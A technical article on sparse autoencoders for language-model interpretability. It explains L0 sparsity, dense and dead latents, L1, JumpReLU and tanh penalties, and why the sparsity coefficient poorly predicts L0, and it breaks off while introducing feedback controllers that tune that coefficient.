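# Target L0 in sparse autoencoders and the controllers that tune the sparsity penalty to reach it

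## Sparse autoencoders and what L0 measures

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to make that activity readable. It takes a vector that the larger network computes at some point and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary of thousands or millions. L0 is the number of directions in that sum, averaged over inputs. Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose an L0. Some designs let the trainer set it directly. In others, the trainer can only adjust a sparsity penalty and observe the resulting L0, though controllers can make these adjustments automatically during training.

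### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each layer, represents every token as a vector, called its activation, with a few hundred to many thousands of entries. Interpreting these entries, or neurons, one at a time mostly fails because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a tiny one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

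Directions look like a better unit than neurons. On the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept it uses as a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions for whatever is present:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i c_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of concept $i$, $c_i$ is how strongly the concept is present (zero for nearly all concepts on any given token), and $b$ is a constant offset. For the token "Canada", *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) suggests that the sum might include directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". These directions are the model's features, though the term is loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions of "feature" and does not commit firmly to any, so any claim about how many features are active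 is also somewhat vague.

A space with $d$ dimensions can have only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis proposes that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular. This causes some interference, because when one feature is active, a reading along another feature's direction picks up a small false signal. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data to see when superposition occurs. With five features and two dimensions, a network represented only the two most important features when all five were active most of the time. It represented more as the features became sparser, meaning that each was active less often. Sparse features are rarely active together, so they rarely interfere, and the network's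 nonlinearity can filter out much of the remaining noise.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark built on synthetic activations, for example, packs 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. The average feature has an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour, where 0 means the two are perpendicular and 1 means they lie on the same line.

### The encoder, the decoder and the latents

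The purpose of an SAE is to undo superposition, given nothing but a large sample of activations. It has one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It turns an activation $x$ with $d$ entries into a vector $f(x)$ with $n$ entries, where $n$ is usually much larger than $d$. The function $\sigma$ removes negative values; in the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces them with zero. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each entry of $f(x)$ by a learned direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$) and sums the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Each of the $n$ hidden units is a latent, and $n$ is the SAE's width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. A year later, Gao, Dupré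 la Tour and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024).

Training reduces the reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, averaged over the data. When there are more latents than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of latents give the same $\hat{x}$, so reconstruction error alone can't determine which combination to use. Bricken and colleagues explain, by analogy with compressed sensing, that the problem becomes solvable if only a few latents can be active at once, and L0 measures this sparsity.

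Chanin and Garriga-Alonso distinguish latents from features, though earlier papers, including their own, use "feature" for both. A latent is a hidden unit of the SAE, which anyone can inspect, while a feature is a conjectured direction in the model under study. Successful training matches latents to features one to one, but when training goes badly, which can happen if L0 is wrong, a latent's decoder direction may mix parts of several features. L0 counts such a latent the same way as one that matches a single feature.

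### Counting active latents

For a single input, L0 is the number of latents with a value above zero:

$$\|f(x)\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x) > 0]$$

The bracket equals 1 when latent $i$ is active and 0 otherwise. This is the per-input L0. The figure that papers report as "the L0 of an SAE" is its average over many inputs. Since the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, there is a second way to write it:

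$$L_0 = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|f(x)\|_0\big] = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the firing rate of latent $i$, the fraction of inputs on which it is active.

The same arithmetic applies to features whose firing rates are known. The smallest toy model of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso has five features, each active with probability 0.4, so the average number active is $5 \times 0.4 = 2$. In one version, they make the first feature correlate with the other four. The average is still 2, because adding averages does not require independence, but the correlation changes the spread. If the five features fired independently, exactly two would be active on about 35% of inputs and none on about 8%. If all five always fired together, every input would have either five active features or none, and the average would still be 2.

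Writing L0 as a sum of firing rates also shows how much each latent contributes. A latent that is active on every token adds 1 to L0, while one that is active on one token in 100,000 adds only 0.00001, so it takes 100,000 of the rarer latents to match the first. In one of the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, the main cluster of latents had firing rates around one in 100,000.

### Spread, dense latents and dead latents

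Suppose an SAE has 1,000 latents and four inputs activate 1, 2, 3 and 10 of them. The L0 is the mean, 16/4 = 4, which is 0.4% of the latents. The median is 2.5. No input activates exactly four latents, and one input accounts for 10 of the 16 activations.

Real SAEs show the same kind of spread. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) train SAEs that keep the largest latent values across a batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents but lets the number vary between inputs. One of their SAEs activates a single latent on some inputs and more than 80 on others. The inputs with the fewest active latents are mostly beginning-of-text tokens, which carry very little information. An L0 of 32 therefore does not imply that a typical token activates 32 latents.

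The average also doesn't show which latents are active. The 16 activations in the example could include one latent that fires on all four inputs and so makes up a quarter of the L0. SAEs trained on language models do contain latents that fire very often. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) calls a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and notes that some fire on as many as half. Dense latents are few, but they contribute a lot to L0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that fewer than 0.06% of latents were this active in its SAEs of width 131,072 trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B. An SAE close to that bound would have about 79 dense latents, which together would contribute about 8 or more to the L0, a large share when the total is below 100.

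There is good evidence that something in the model's activations produces dense latents, so they are probably not just a training failure to subtract from L0. Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, deleted the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Very few dense latents came back. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents reappeared. Some dense latents also have identifiable functions, such as tracking how far the current token is from the start of the sentence.

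High-frequency latents also tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs two latents to represent both directions along a line. Such a pair can add a large fraction of 1 to L0 while representing only one quantity. However, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found high-frequency latents harder to interpret than the rest. The two findings are compatible, because a latent can reflect the model faithfully and still be of little use to a human reader.

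Dead latents are the opposite case. In the four-input example, at most 16 different latents fired, so at least 984 of the 1,000 never did, but four inputs are far too few to call a latent dead. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. Only 7% were dead in their 16-million-latent SAE, for which they tied the encoder to the decoder at initialisation and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. A dead latent adds nothing to L0, so an SAE with 100 live latents and 900 dead ones can have the same L0 as one in which all 1,000 are in use. A trainer who watches only L0 will miss the difference.

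### Where "active" begins

The definition above counts any value greater than zero, however small, so L0 depends on how $\sigma$ treats weak signals. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that a ReLU removes negative values but lets small positive ones through, and each of these counts as a full active latent. If an input gives three latents values of 0.02, 0.3 and 1.5 before $\sigma$, the per-input L0 is 3 under a ReLU, 2 with a threshold of 0.1, and 1 with a threshold of 0.5.

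JumpReLU SAEs make this threshold an explicit part of the network. Each latent has its own learned threshold $\theta_i$; values below it become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. Rajamanoharan and colleagues motivate the design with a latent whose value is high when its feature is present and low, though not always negative, when the feature is absent. A ReLU would leave this latent weakly active on many inputs that lack the feature. Lowering the latent's bias would remove these false activations, but it would also reduce every correct activation by the same amount. A separate threshold removes the false activations without changing the correct ones.

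L0 counts weak and strong activations equally, although weak ones tend to be less reliable evidence of what a latent detects. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens. Only 25% of the tokens that barely activated the latent were Arabic, compared with 98% of those that raised its value above 5.

The choice of tokens also matters, though less. Rajamanoharan and colleagues exclude padding and the markers for the start and end of a text when they compute L0. In sequences of 128 tokens, including a start marker that activates only one latent would lower an average L0 of 32 by about a quarter of a latent. The effect is small, but two published L0 figures are strictly comparable only if they were computed the same way on similar text.

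### L1, density and the true L0

L0 is easy to confuse with L1, the sum of the latents' values, $\sum_i |f_i(x)|$, which depends on how strongly latents fire as well as on how many do. An input that activates three latents at 0.1 has an L0 of 3 and an L1 of 0.3, while one that activates a single latent at 5 has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5, so the second input is sparser by L0 but less sparse by L1. L1 also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Halving every latent's value and doubling every decoder direction halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction and L0 unchanged. People who train sparse autoencoders penalize L1 as a stand-in for L0, the quantity they care about, because L1 is smooth enough for gradient descent to work with.

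Density is L0 divided by the number of latents, so it changes with width even when L0 does not. Gemma Scope 2, a public suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, offers three levels of sparsity. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which draws on the model cards, their target L0s are about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150, and the SAEs come in widths of about 16,000 and 262,000 latents. At the middle level, an L0 of 30–60 means a density of roughly 0.18–0.37% in the narrow SAE and 0.011–0.023% in the wide one. The wide SAE has one-sixteenth the density, but a person inspecting one token has just as many active latents to read. Bricken and colleagues also apply "density" to single latents, meaning what is called the firing rate above. Averaging the firing rates of all the latents gives the density of the SAE.

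The true L0 is the average number of features active per input. It depends on the data, not on the SAE. Someone who generates synthetic data decides which features fire and can count them. The true L0 is 2 in the five-feature toy model and 34 in the standard configuration of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark. For the benchmark's 16,384 features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 latents, on the grounds that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well. Some of the 34 features active on a typical input will then have no latent of their own, so it is unclear whether the SAE should also aim for an L0 of 34.

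Nobody knows the true L0 of a real language model, and it may not be fully well defined. For example, a signal for position in the sentence has some value at every token, and it is a matter of convention whether to call it "active" everywhere or only when it is large.

### Explained variance

L0 covers the sparsity half of an SAE's task. For the reconstruction half, the usual summary is explained variance:

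$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|x\|_2^2\big] - \big\|\mathbb{E}[x]\big\|_2^2}$$

The numerator is the average reconstruction error. The denominator is the total variance of the activations, which equals the average error from always outputting the mean activation. If the total variance is 50 and the SAE's average error is 10, the explained variance is $1 - 10/50 = 0.8$. A perfect SAE scores 1, one that does no better than the mean scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. Some papers instead report the complement, 0.2 in this example, as normalised error or the fraction of variance unexplained.

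Percentages like this depend a good deal on the baseline. Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with their largest SAE's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. Against a baseline that replaces the activations with zeros, the SAE recovered 98.2% of the performance, yet the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Explained variance uses a stricter baseline than zeros, but it treats all directions in activation space alike, whether or not the model relies on them.

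For a fixed training method and width, a lower L0 generally reduces explained variance, so the trainer has to choose an L0 that balances the two. The first problem is making training end at that L0. If the SAE keeps a set number of the largest latents, the trainer sets that number directly. With an L1 or JumpReLU SAE, the trainer can set only the sparsity coefficient, which is the weight of the penalty in the loss, and cannot know in advance which coefficient will produce an L0 of, for example, 40.

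Choosing an L0 is harder. Gao and colleagues mention a limiting case in which the reconstruction score and L0 are no help. An infinitely wide SAE that activates one latent per input could assign a latent to every possible activation, reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1, and reveal nothing about the model's structure. Practical SAEs are far from that limit, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a milder version of the problem affects most commonly used SAEs, whose L0 they believe is too low for the latents to match the model's features.

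## How L1 and JumpReLU penalties determine L0

Training an L1 or JumpReLU SAE minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

where λ is the sparsity coefficient and $S$ is the penalty: the L1 of the latents in an L1 SAE, and simply the number of active latents in the original JumpReLU design. The L0 at the end of training is a by-product of the trade between error and penalty. An SAE with a single latent is enough to show how this trade works, and it already contains most of the reasons why λ is a poor guide to L0.

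### One latent under each penalty

For a single latent with a unit-length decoder direction and value $a \ge 0$, the squared error along that direction is $(x-a)^2$, where $x > 0$ is the input's component along it. The squared error at right angles to that direction does not depend on $a$.

With an L1 penalty, the quantity to minimise is $(x-a)^2 + \lambda a$. Its derivative with respect to $a$ is $-2(x-a) + \lambda$, which is zero at $a = x - \lambda/2$. If that value is negative, the best allowed choice is zero, so

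$$a = \max(0,\; x - \lambda/2)$$

With a penalty on the count, the quantity is $(x-a)^2 + \lambda \cdot \mathbf{1}[a > 0]$. Every nonzero $a$ now costs the same λ, so an active latent should equal $x$ exactly, for a total cost of λ. An inactive latent costs $x^2$. The latent should therefore keep $x$ whole when $x^2$ exceeds λ, and otherwise be zero. For λ = 1, the two rules give:

| Component $x$ | Value under L1 | Value under the count penalty |
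|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

L1 lowers every active value by the same 0.5, which is 17% of the strong value and 42% of the weaker one. This minimizes the total loss, even though it makes the reconstruction less accurate. For $x = 3$, the value 2.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 2.5, for a total loss of 2.75, while a perfect reconstruction would give a total loss of 3.

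In the table, the same latents are active under both rules, but only because of the values chosen. The cutoff is λ/2 = 0.5 under the L1 penalty and √λ = 1 under the count penalty. A component of 0.8 would therefore make a latent active under L1, with a value of 0.3, but leave it inactive under the count penalty. So the same λ can produce different L0s under different penalties.

The L1 rule is a ReLU with a bias of −λ/2, and the count rule is a JumpReLU with a threshold of √λ. Under either rule, a latent's firing rate is the share of inputs whose component is above the cutoff. L0 is the sum of these rates over all latents, so the effect of λ on L0 depends on how the components are distributed, which isn't known in advance.

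### Shrinkage in trained L1 SAEs

The lowering of active values is called shrinkage, and it also occurs in SAEs with many thousands of latents. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) measures it by finding the single factor that best rescales an SAE's reconstructions. The paper reports the inverse of that factor, so 1 means no bias and anything lower means shrinkage.

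For L1 SAEs on the attention outputs of layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B, the score was 0.895 at an L0 of 329.7 and 0.715 at an L0 of 10.8. The sparser SAE's reconstructions would have to be about 40% larger to fit the activations best. The one-latent rule predicts the direction of this drop, because a sparser SAE needs a larger λ, which subtracts more. But some of the SAEs on Gemma-7B's residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to, scored above 1, mostly when a large majority of their latents were dead.

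The L1 penalty seems to make an SAE's directions worse as well as shrinking its latents' values. In an experiment on a one-layer model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze an L1 SAE's directions and learned a new scale and shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between the L1 SAE and their Gated SAE, which uses separate calculations to decide whether a latent is active and how strong it is.

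Because L1 depends on scale, training could also lower the penalty just by shrinking the latents' values and lengthening the decoder directions. The usual fix is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Another is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction before adding it to the penalty, so that this rescaling leaves the penalty unchanged.

### Training a JumpReLU threshold

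The count penalty causes no shrinkage, but ordinary gradient descent cannot optimize it. Each latent $i$ has a pre-activation $\pi_i$, its value before the activation function, and a learned threshold $\theta_i$. The latent's output is $\pi_i H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$, where the step function $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. The penalty is λ times the sum of $H(\pi_i - \theta_i)$ over all latents.

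Suppose the threshold is 1 and four inputs give pre-activations of 0.4, 0.97, 1.02 and 3. Raising the threshold to 1.01 changes nothing, because no pre-activation lies between 1 and 1.01. The loss on these inputs, as a function of the threshold, is flat except for jumps at 0.4, 0.97, 1.02 and 3. The gradient is zero on the flat parts, so an optimiser that follows it would never move the threshold.

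The step penalty gives no gradient to the encoder and decoder weights either. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*, accept this and train the weights only to reconstruct the activations, leaving the thresholds alone to control sparsity.

To train the thresholds, they use the fact that the loss averaged over all inputs is smooth even though the loss on each input is not. In a large dataset, some inputs lie very close to any given threshold. Raising the threshold slightly switches the latent off on a small fraction of inputs, and the average loss changes slightly in response. The derivative is

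$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\, p_i(\theta_i)$$

$$I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $p_i(\theta_i)$ is the density of pre-activations at the threshold, in other words how many inputs a small move affects.

The bracket compares the latent's marginal reconstruction benefit, which is the squared error it removes on inputs that only just activate it, with λ, the penalty avoided by switching it off. When the benefit is below λ, the derivative is negative, so gradient descent raises the threshold and the latent fires less often. When the benefit is above λ, the threshold falls. The threshold settles where the two are equal.

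In the one-latent case, a latent just at its threshold accounts for a component of size θ and removes θ² of squared error. The bracket becomes θ² − λ, which is zero at θ = √λ, the same cutoff as before. With λ = 1, the bracket is −0.36 at a threshold of 0.8, so the threshold rises, and 0.44 at a threshold of 1.2, so the threshold falls.

### The straight-through estimate and its bandwidth

Training still needs an estimate of this derivative from a batch of inputs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a straight-through estimator, which computes the outputs with the true step function but substitutes an invented derivative when it computes gradients. Their substitute is a narrow rectangle of width ε and height 1/ε, centred on the threshold. For a batch of $N$ inputs, the resulting gradient is

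$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon} \sum_{\alpha=1}^{N} \big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\, K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where $K$ is 1 if its argument is between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise. Only inputs whose pre-activation is within ε/2 of the threshold contribute. The substitute derivative may look arbitrary, but the authors prove that this sum is a standard statistical estimate, a kernel density estimate, of the true derivative of the average loss.

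The four inputs above can serve as a batch if the SAE has only this latent and its pre-activation equals the input's component. With θ = 1, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the window runs from 0.95 to 1.05 and contains two of the inputs. At 0.97 the latent is off, so the whole component is missing from the reconstruction, and $I = 2 \times 1 \times 0.97 = 1.94$. At 1.02 the latent is on and reconstructs the component perfectly, so $I = 0$. Subtracting λ gives 0.94 and −1, which add up to −0.06. Dividing by $N\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives an estimated derivative of −0.15. The true derivative is zero because θ = √λ, so the estimate from these two inputs has a small error.

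The width ε, called the bandwidth, affects both the size and the kind of these errors. A narrow window makes the gradient estimate noisy because few inputs fall inside it. With ε = 0.02, the window would run from 0.99 to 1.01 and contain no inputs, so this batch would give no gradient. A wide window makes the estimate biased because it counts inputs that a slight change in the threshold wouldn't affect. With ε = 5, it would count the input at 3.

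Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried several bandwidths and chose 0.001, with activations scaled to a mean squared norm of 1 and batches of 4,096. They also started every threshold at 0.001. These settings worked for models from a single layer up to Gemma 2 9B, though they suspect there are more principled ways to choose the bandwidth. Triangular and Gaussian windows gave similar results to the rectangular one.

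### Anthropic's tanh penalty

A penalty can also lie between L1 and the count. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of informal research notes from January of that year, describes a recipe for JumpReLU SAEs with the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\big(c\, |f_i(x)|\, \|d_i\|_2\big), \qquad c = 4$$

Tanh rises steeply from zero and levels off at 1. If the decoder direction has length 1, a latent with a value of 0.1 adds 0.38 to the sum, a value of 0.5 adds 0.96, and a value of 1 adds 0.999. The sum is therefore close to a count of the active latents, except that the weakest ones add much less than 1.

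In the one-latent case with λ = 1, the tanh penalty gives the same answers as the count to within 0.001: 3, 1.2 and 0 for the three components in the table. It therefore reduces the main problem with L1, the shrinkage of strong activations. Unlike the step, it also has a slope for small values, so active latents with small values can pass a gradient to the encoder weights.

Anthropic had already tried a tanh penalty on SAEs without JumpReLU. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that these SAEs preserved more of the language model's performance at a given L0 than L1 SAEs did, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of latents that fired very often, some on more than 10% of inputs. Varying both constants in the penalty over a wide range didn't fix the problem, so Anthropic put the method aside.

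In a later note, Anthropic took a milder view, saying that frequent latents seem to be a common result of methods that reduce shrinkage and look harmful at high L0 but not at low L0. This matters when comparing penalties because two SAEs with the same L0 but different penalties may differ greatly in how much of that L0 comes from frequent latents.

It is hard to say how much the tanh penalty contributes to the 2025 recipe, because Anthropic made other changes too and did not test every change separately. It let the straight-through gradient reach all the parameters instead of only the thresholds, changed the initialisation, and added a small penalty on latents that do not fire, which greatly reduced the number of dead latents. The recipe as a whole seems to make λ easier to work with. In one practitioner's experience, the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE with the original step penalty may barely fall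 during the first billion tokens, whatever the coefficient, while with Anthropic's recipe L0 responds to λ much as it does in an L1 SAE.

### Why the coefficient does not fix L0

With the count penalty, one more active latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than λ. Let $E(L_0)$ be the lowest error that any SAE of a given width can reach at each L0. Minimising $E(L_0) + \lambda L_0$ gives the L0 where the slope of $E$ is −λ. Choosing λ therefore sets the slope, but the L0 at which $E$ has that slope depends on the activations.

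For example, suppose that the error is $100/L_0$ at one layer and $400/L_0$ at another. The slopes are $-100/L_0^2$ and $-400/L_0^2$. A coefficient of 0.0625 then gives an L0 of 40 at the first layer and 80 at the second. A trainer can't predict these values from the coefficient alone, and can't draw the error curves without training SAEs first.

Whether a latent removes enough error to outweigh its penalty depends on what the other latents already reconstruct, which changes as they learn. Suppose that an input consists of 2 units of one latent's direction, and that a second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. On its own, the second latent could reconstruct a component of 1.2 and remove 1.44 of squared error, which outweighs a penalty of 1. Once the first latent has learned to reconstruct the input, the second has no error left to remove and should stay off. So the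 L0 for a given λ depends on which latents the SAE has, and thus on its width and on how far training has progressed.

The relation between λ and L0 is irregular in trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues list both values for dozens of L1 SAEs in their Gated SAE paper. On the attention outputs of Gemma-7B's layer 20, L0 was 12.3 at λ = 8 × 10⁻⁵, 32.6 at half that coefficient, 97.3 at a quarter and 329.7 at an eighth. The successive halvings multiplied L0 by 2.7, 3.0 and 3.4, so L0 can't be extrapolated to other values of λ using a fixed ratio.

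L0 is not inversely proportional to λ in this series, so scaling λ from a single run can miss the target L0. One run had an L0 of 10.8 at λ = 9 × 10⁻⁵. If L0 were inversely proportional to λ, a coefficient of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ would give an L0 of 40, but interpolating between the neighbouring runs gives around 70. Each wrong guess uses up a training run, and the runs in that paper took up to about 47 hours.

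A coefficient that works at one place in a model may not work at another. All the SAEs in this table have 196,608 latents and the same learning rate:

| Activations in Gemma-7B | L0 at λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | L0 at λ = 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 13, residual stream | 22.2 | 101.3 |
| Layer 13, MLP output | 29.4 | 610.0 |
| Layer 20, MLP output | 26.0 | 321.1 |
| Layer 20, attention output | 25.1 | 329.7 |

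(The MLP is the part of a layer that processes each token separately.) The four L0s are fairly close at the larger coefficient but differ by a factor of six at the smaller one, so a single λ may not suit all four SAEs. Dead latents account for some of this difference. At the smaller coefficient, only 4.6% of the latents were alive in the residual-stream SAE, compared with 79% in the attention SAE.

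Dead latents can make L0 rise with λ instead of fall. On the residual stream of layer 20, L0 was 39.1 in the SAE trained with λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 46.4 in the one trained with λ = 4 × 10⁻⁵, because 36% of latents were alive in the first and nearly all in the second.

L0 varies between layers in more than one model, and dead latents don't explain all of the variation. In EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B, the same coefficient of 3 × 10⁻⁵ gave L0s between 52.0 and 91.9 on the attention outputs of five layers. The learning rate also affected L0. On the MLP outputs of Gemma-7B's layer 13, two SAEs with that coefficient had L0s of 44.8 and 80.8 at different learning rates. Two runs on the MLP outputs of layer 20, for which the paper lists the same coefficient, width and learning rate, finished at 68.1 and 75.6, so those settings don't fully determine L0.

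### Activation scale, warm-up and training length

Some differences between published coefficients reflect only the scale of the activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared error, doubles an L1 penalty, and leaves a count of active latents unchanged. To keep the same latents active, the trainer has to double the L1 coefficient or quadruple the coefficient of a count penalty. With a tanh penalty, the constant $c$ also has to change, because it determines which values are large enough to count fully.

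Trainers therefore usually rescale the activations first. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the mean squared norm to 1 for their JumpReLU SAEs. Anthropic sets the average norm to the square root of the number of dimensions, so that a coefficient means the same thing for models of different sizes. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, that norm is 64. At a norm of 1, Anthropic's suggested coefficient of 20 would become roughly 20/4,096, or 0.005, if the tanh penalty is treated as a count. Its bandwidth of 2 would become about 0.03, some thirty times the bandwidth in *Jumping Ahead*.

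A common scale makes coefficients easier to transfer but does not make L0 predictable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the reconstruction error by the average activation norm for their L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B and Pythia-2.8B, which makes the error and the L1 penalty grow at the same rate, but the differences between layers in the table remained.

The coefficient is also rarely constant during training. Most trainers start it at zero and raise it gradually, a practice called warm-up. One reason is that a strong penalty can kill latents before training has given them useful directions, a problem Anthropic describes as a constant struggle in SAE training. The warm-up lasts for the first 10,000 steps in *Jumping Ahead*, about 0.5% of a run of 8 billion tokens, and for the entire run in Anthropic's 2025 recipe.

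With the longer schedule, L0 halfway through training is a poor predictor of the final L0, because λ has reached only half its final value. L0 can fall a long way during training, as when Anthropic sets the encoder's biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input at the start, hundreds of times as many as in a typical finished SAE. Stopping such a run early would leave the SAE with a smaller λ than planned, as well as less training.

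How L0 changes during training can affect an SAE in ways that the final L0 does not reflect. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained JumpReLU SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with two schedules. In Anthropic's schedule, L0 starts high and falls. In the other, they set the encoder biases to zero and held λ fixed, so L0 was fairly low from the start.

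The experiment was meant to test an initialisation that reduces dead latents by pointing latents into the part of activation space that attention outputs mainly occupy. If L0 stayed high for long, at around half the number of dimensions, the latents' directions drifted out of that region and the initialisation helped less. Two SAEs could therefore end with the same λ and a similar L0 but different learned directions.

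L0 depends on training length even when λ is constant, because L0 keeps changing until the weights and thresholds settle. For their L1 SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the loss levelled off after just over a billion tokens. They also periodically reinitialised rarely firing latents, which raised L0 each time. They note that this makes coefficients difficult to compare, because a run's L0 depends partly on when latents were last reinitialised.

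### Missed targets and a plateau

As a result, trainers who aim for a particular L0 often reach it only approximately. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types for *SAEBench*, which compares them on eight measures of quality. For each combination of layer, width and type, they aimed for L0s of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They could set these directly for the types that keep a fixed number of the largest latent values. They warn that the SAEs with a sparsity penalty may not match the targets exactly, even though all were trained on normalised activations from the same data in the same order.

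These misses make SAEs harder to compare, because many of the benchmark's scores depend strongly on L0. A penalty-trained SAE could look better or worse than another just because it finished at a different L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend training several SAEs of each type across a range of L0s and comparing the resulting curves. To study the effect of width, they average scores over L0s from 40 to 200, but they caution against ranking the types by those averages because each type's L0s are spread differently within the range.

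Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used Anthropic's recipe, with its tanh penalty, to train JumpReLU SAEs on a toy model with 50 perpendicular features and a true L0 of 11. In this setting, however, L0 was insensitive to the coefficient, staying close to 11 over a wide part of the range they tried. They credit the training method with finding the correct L0 without being given it.

The one-latent case suggests why. Suppose a latent's component is between 2 and 4 when its feature is present and between 0 and 0.5 otherwise. With a count penalty, any cutoff from 0.5 to 2 separates the two groups. Since the cutoff is √λ, every λ from 0.25 to 4 gives the same firing rate, a sixteenfold range. No pre-activations fall inside the gap, so the density in the threshold gradient is zero there and the threshold does not move. An L1 penalty would also give a constant firing rate for λ from 1 to 4, but the shrinkage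 would grow from 0.5 to 2 over that range.

The toy model has these wide gaps because its features are perpendicular, so when a feature is absent, the others contribute nothing along its direction. In a language model, superposition produces many small and medium-sized components that can fill the gap, and some features may vary continuously from weak to strong. The plateau should therefore narrow or disappear. The L1 SAEs on Gemma-7B's layer 20 attention outputs showed no sign of a plateau, as L0 rose about thirtyfold while λ fell to a ninth. This is only weak evidence about tanh, because both the penalty and the kind of data were different. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that something similar does happen in language models for individual latents. On Gemma 2 2B, their JumpReLU SAEs performed better at high L0 than SAEs with a single threshold for all latents. They think this is because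 each threshold can stay near its own correct value.

A target L0 is easier to reach if it lies on a plateau. In the toy model, almost any reasonable λ would work for a target of 11, but a target of 8 would require a λ large enough to switch latents off while their features are present. The trainer can search for that value over a series of complete runs or have a controller adjust λ within a single run.

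## How a controller tunes the coefficient during training

A controller measures L0 during training, raises λ when L0 is above the target and lowers λ when it is below. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso wrote a controller of this kind for SynthSAEBench to compare L1 and JumpReLU SAEs with other types at equal L0. Most of the design deals with L0 being noisy from batch to batch and responding late to changes in λ.

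### Feedback control

A feedback controller repeatedly measures an output, compares it with a target, and adjusts an input. Here the output is L0 and the input is a multiplier $m$ on the sparsity coefficient. The error is L0 minus its target.

Proportional control sets the input according to the current error. Suppose L0 is 40 at $m = 1$ and falls by 15 for every 1 added to $m$, so a target of 25 needs $m = 2$. A proportional rule might set $m$ to 1 plus 0.1 times the error. It would settle at $m = 1.6$ and an L0 of 31, where the error of 6 keeps $m$ at 1.6. It can't settle at 25, because an error of zero would send $m$ back to 1. Multiplying the error by more than 0.1 would narrow the gap but not close it.

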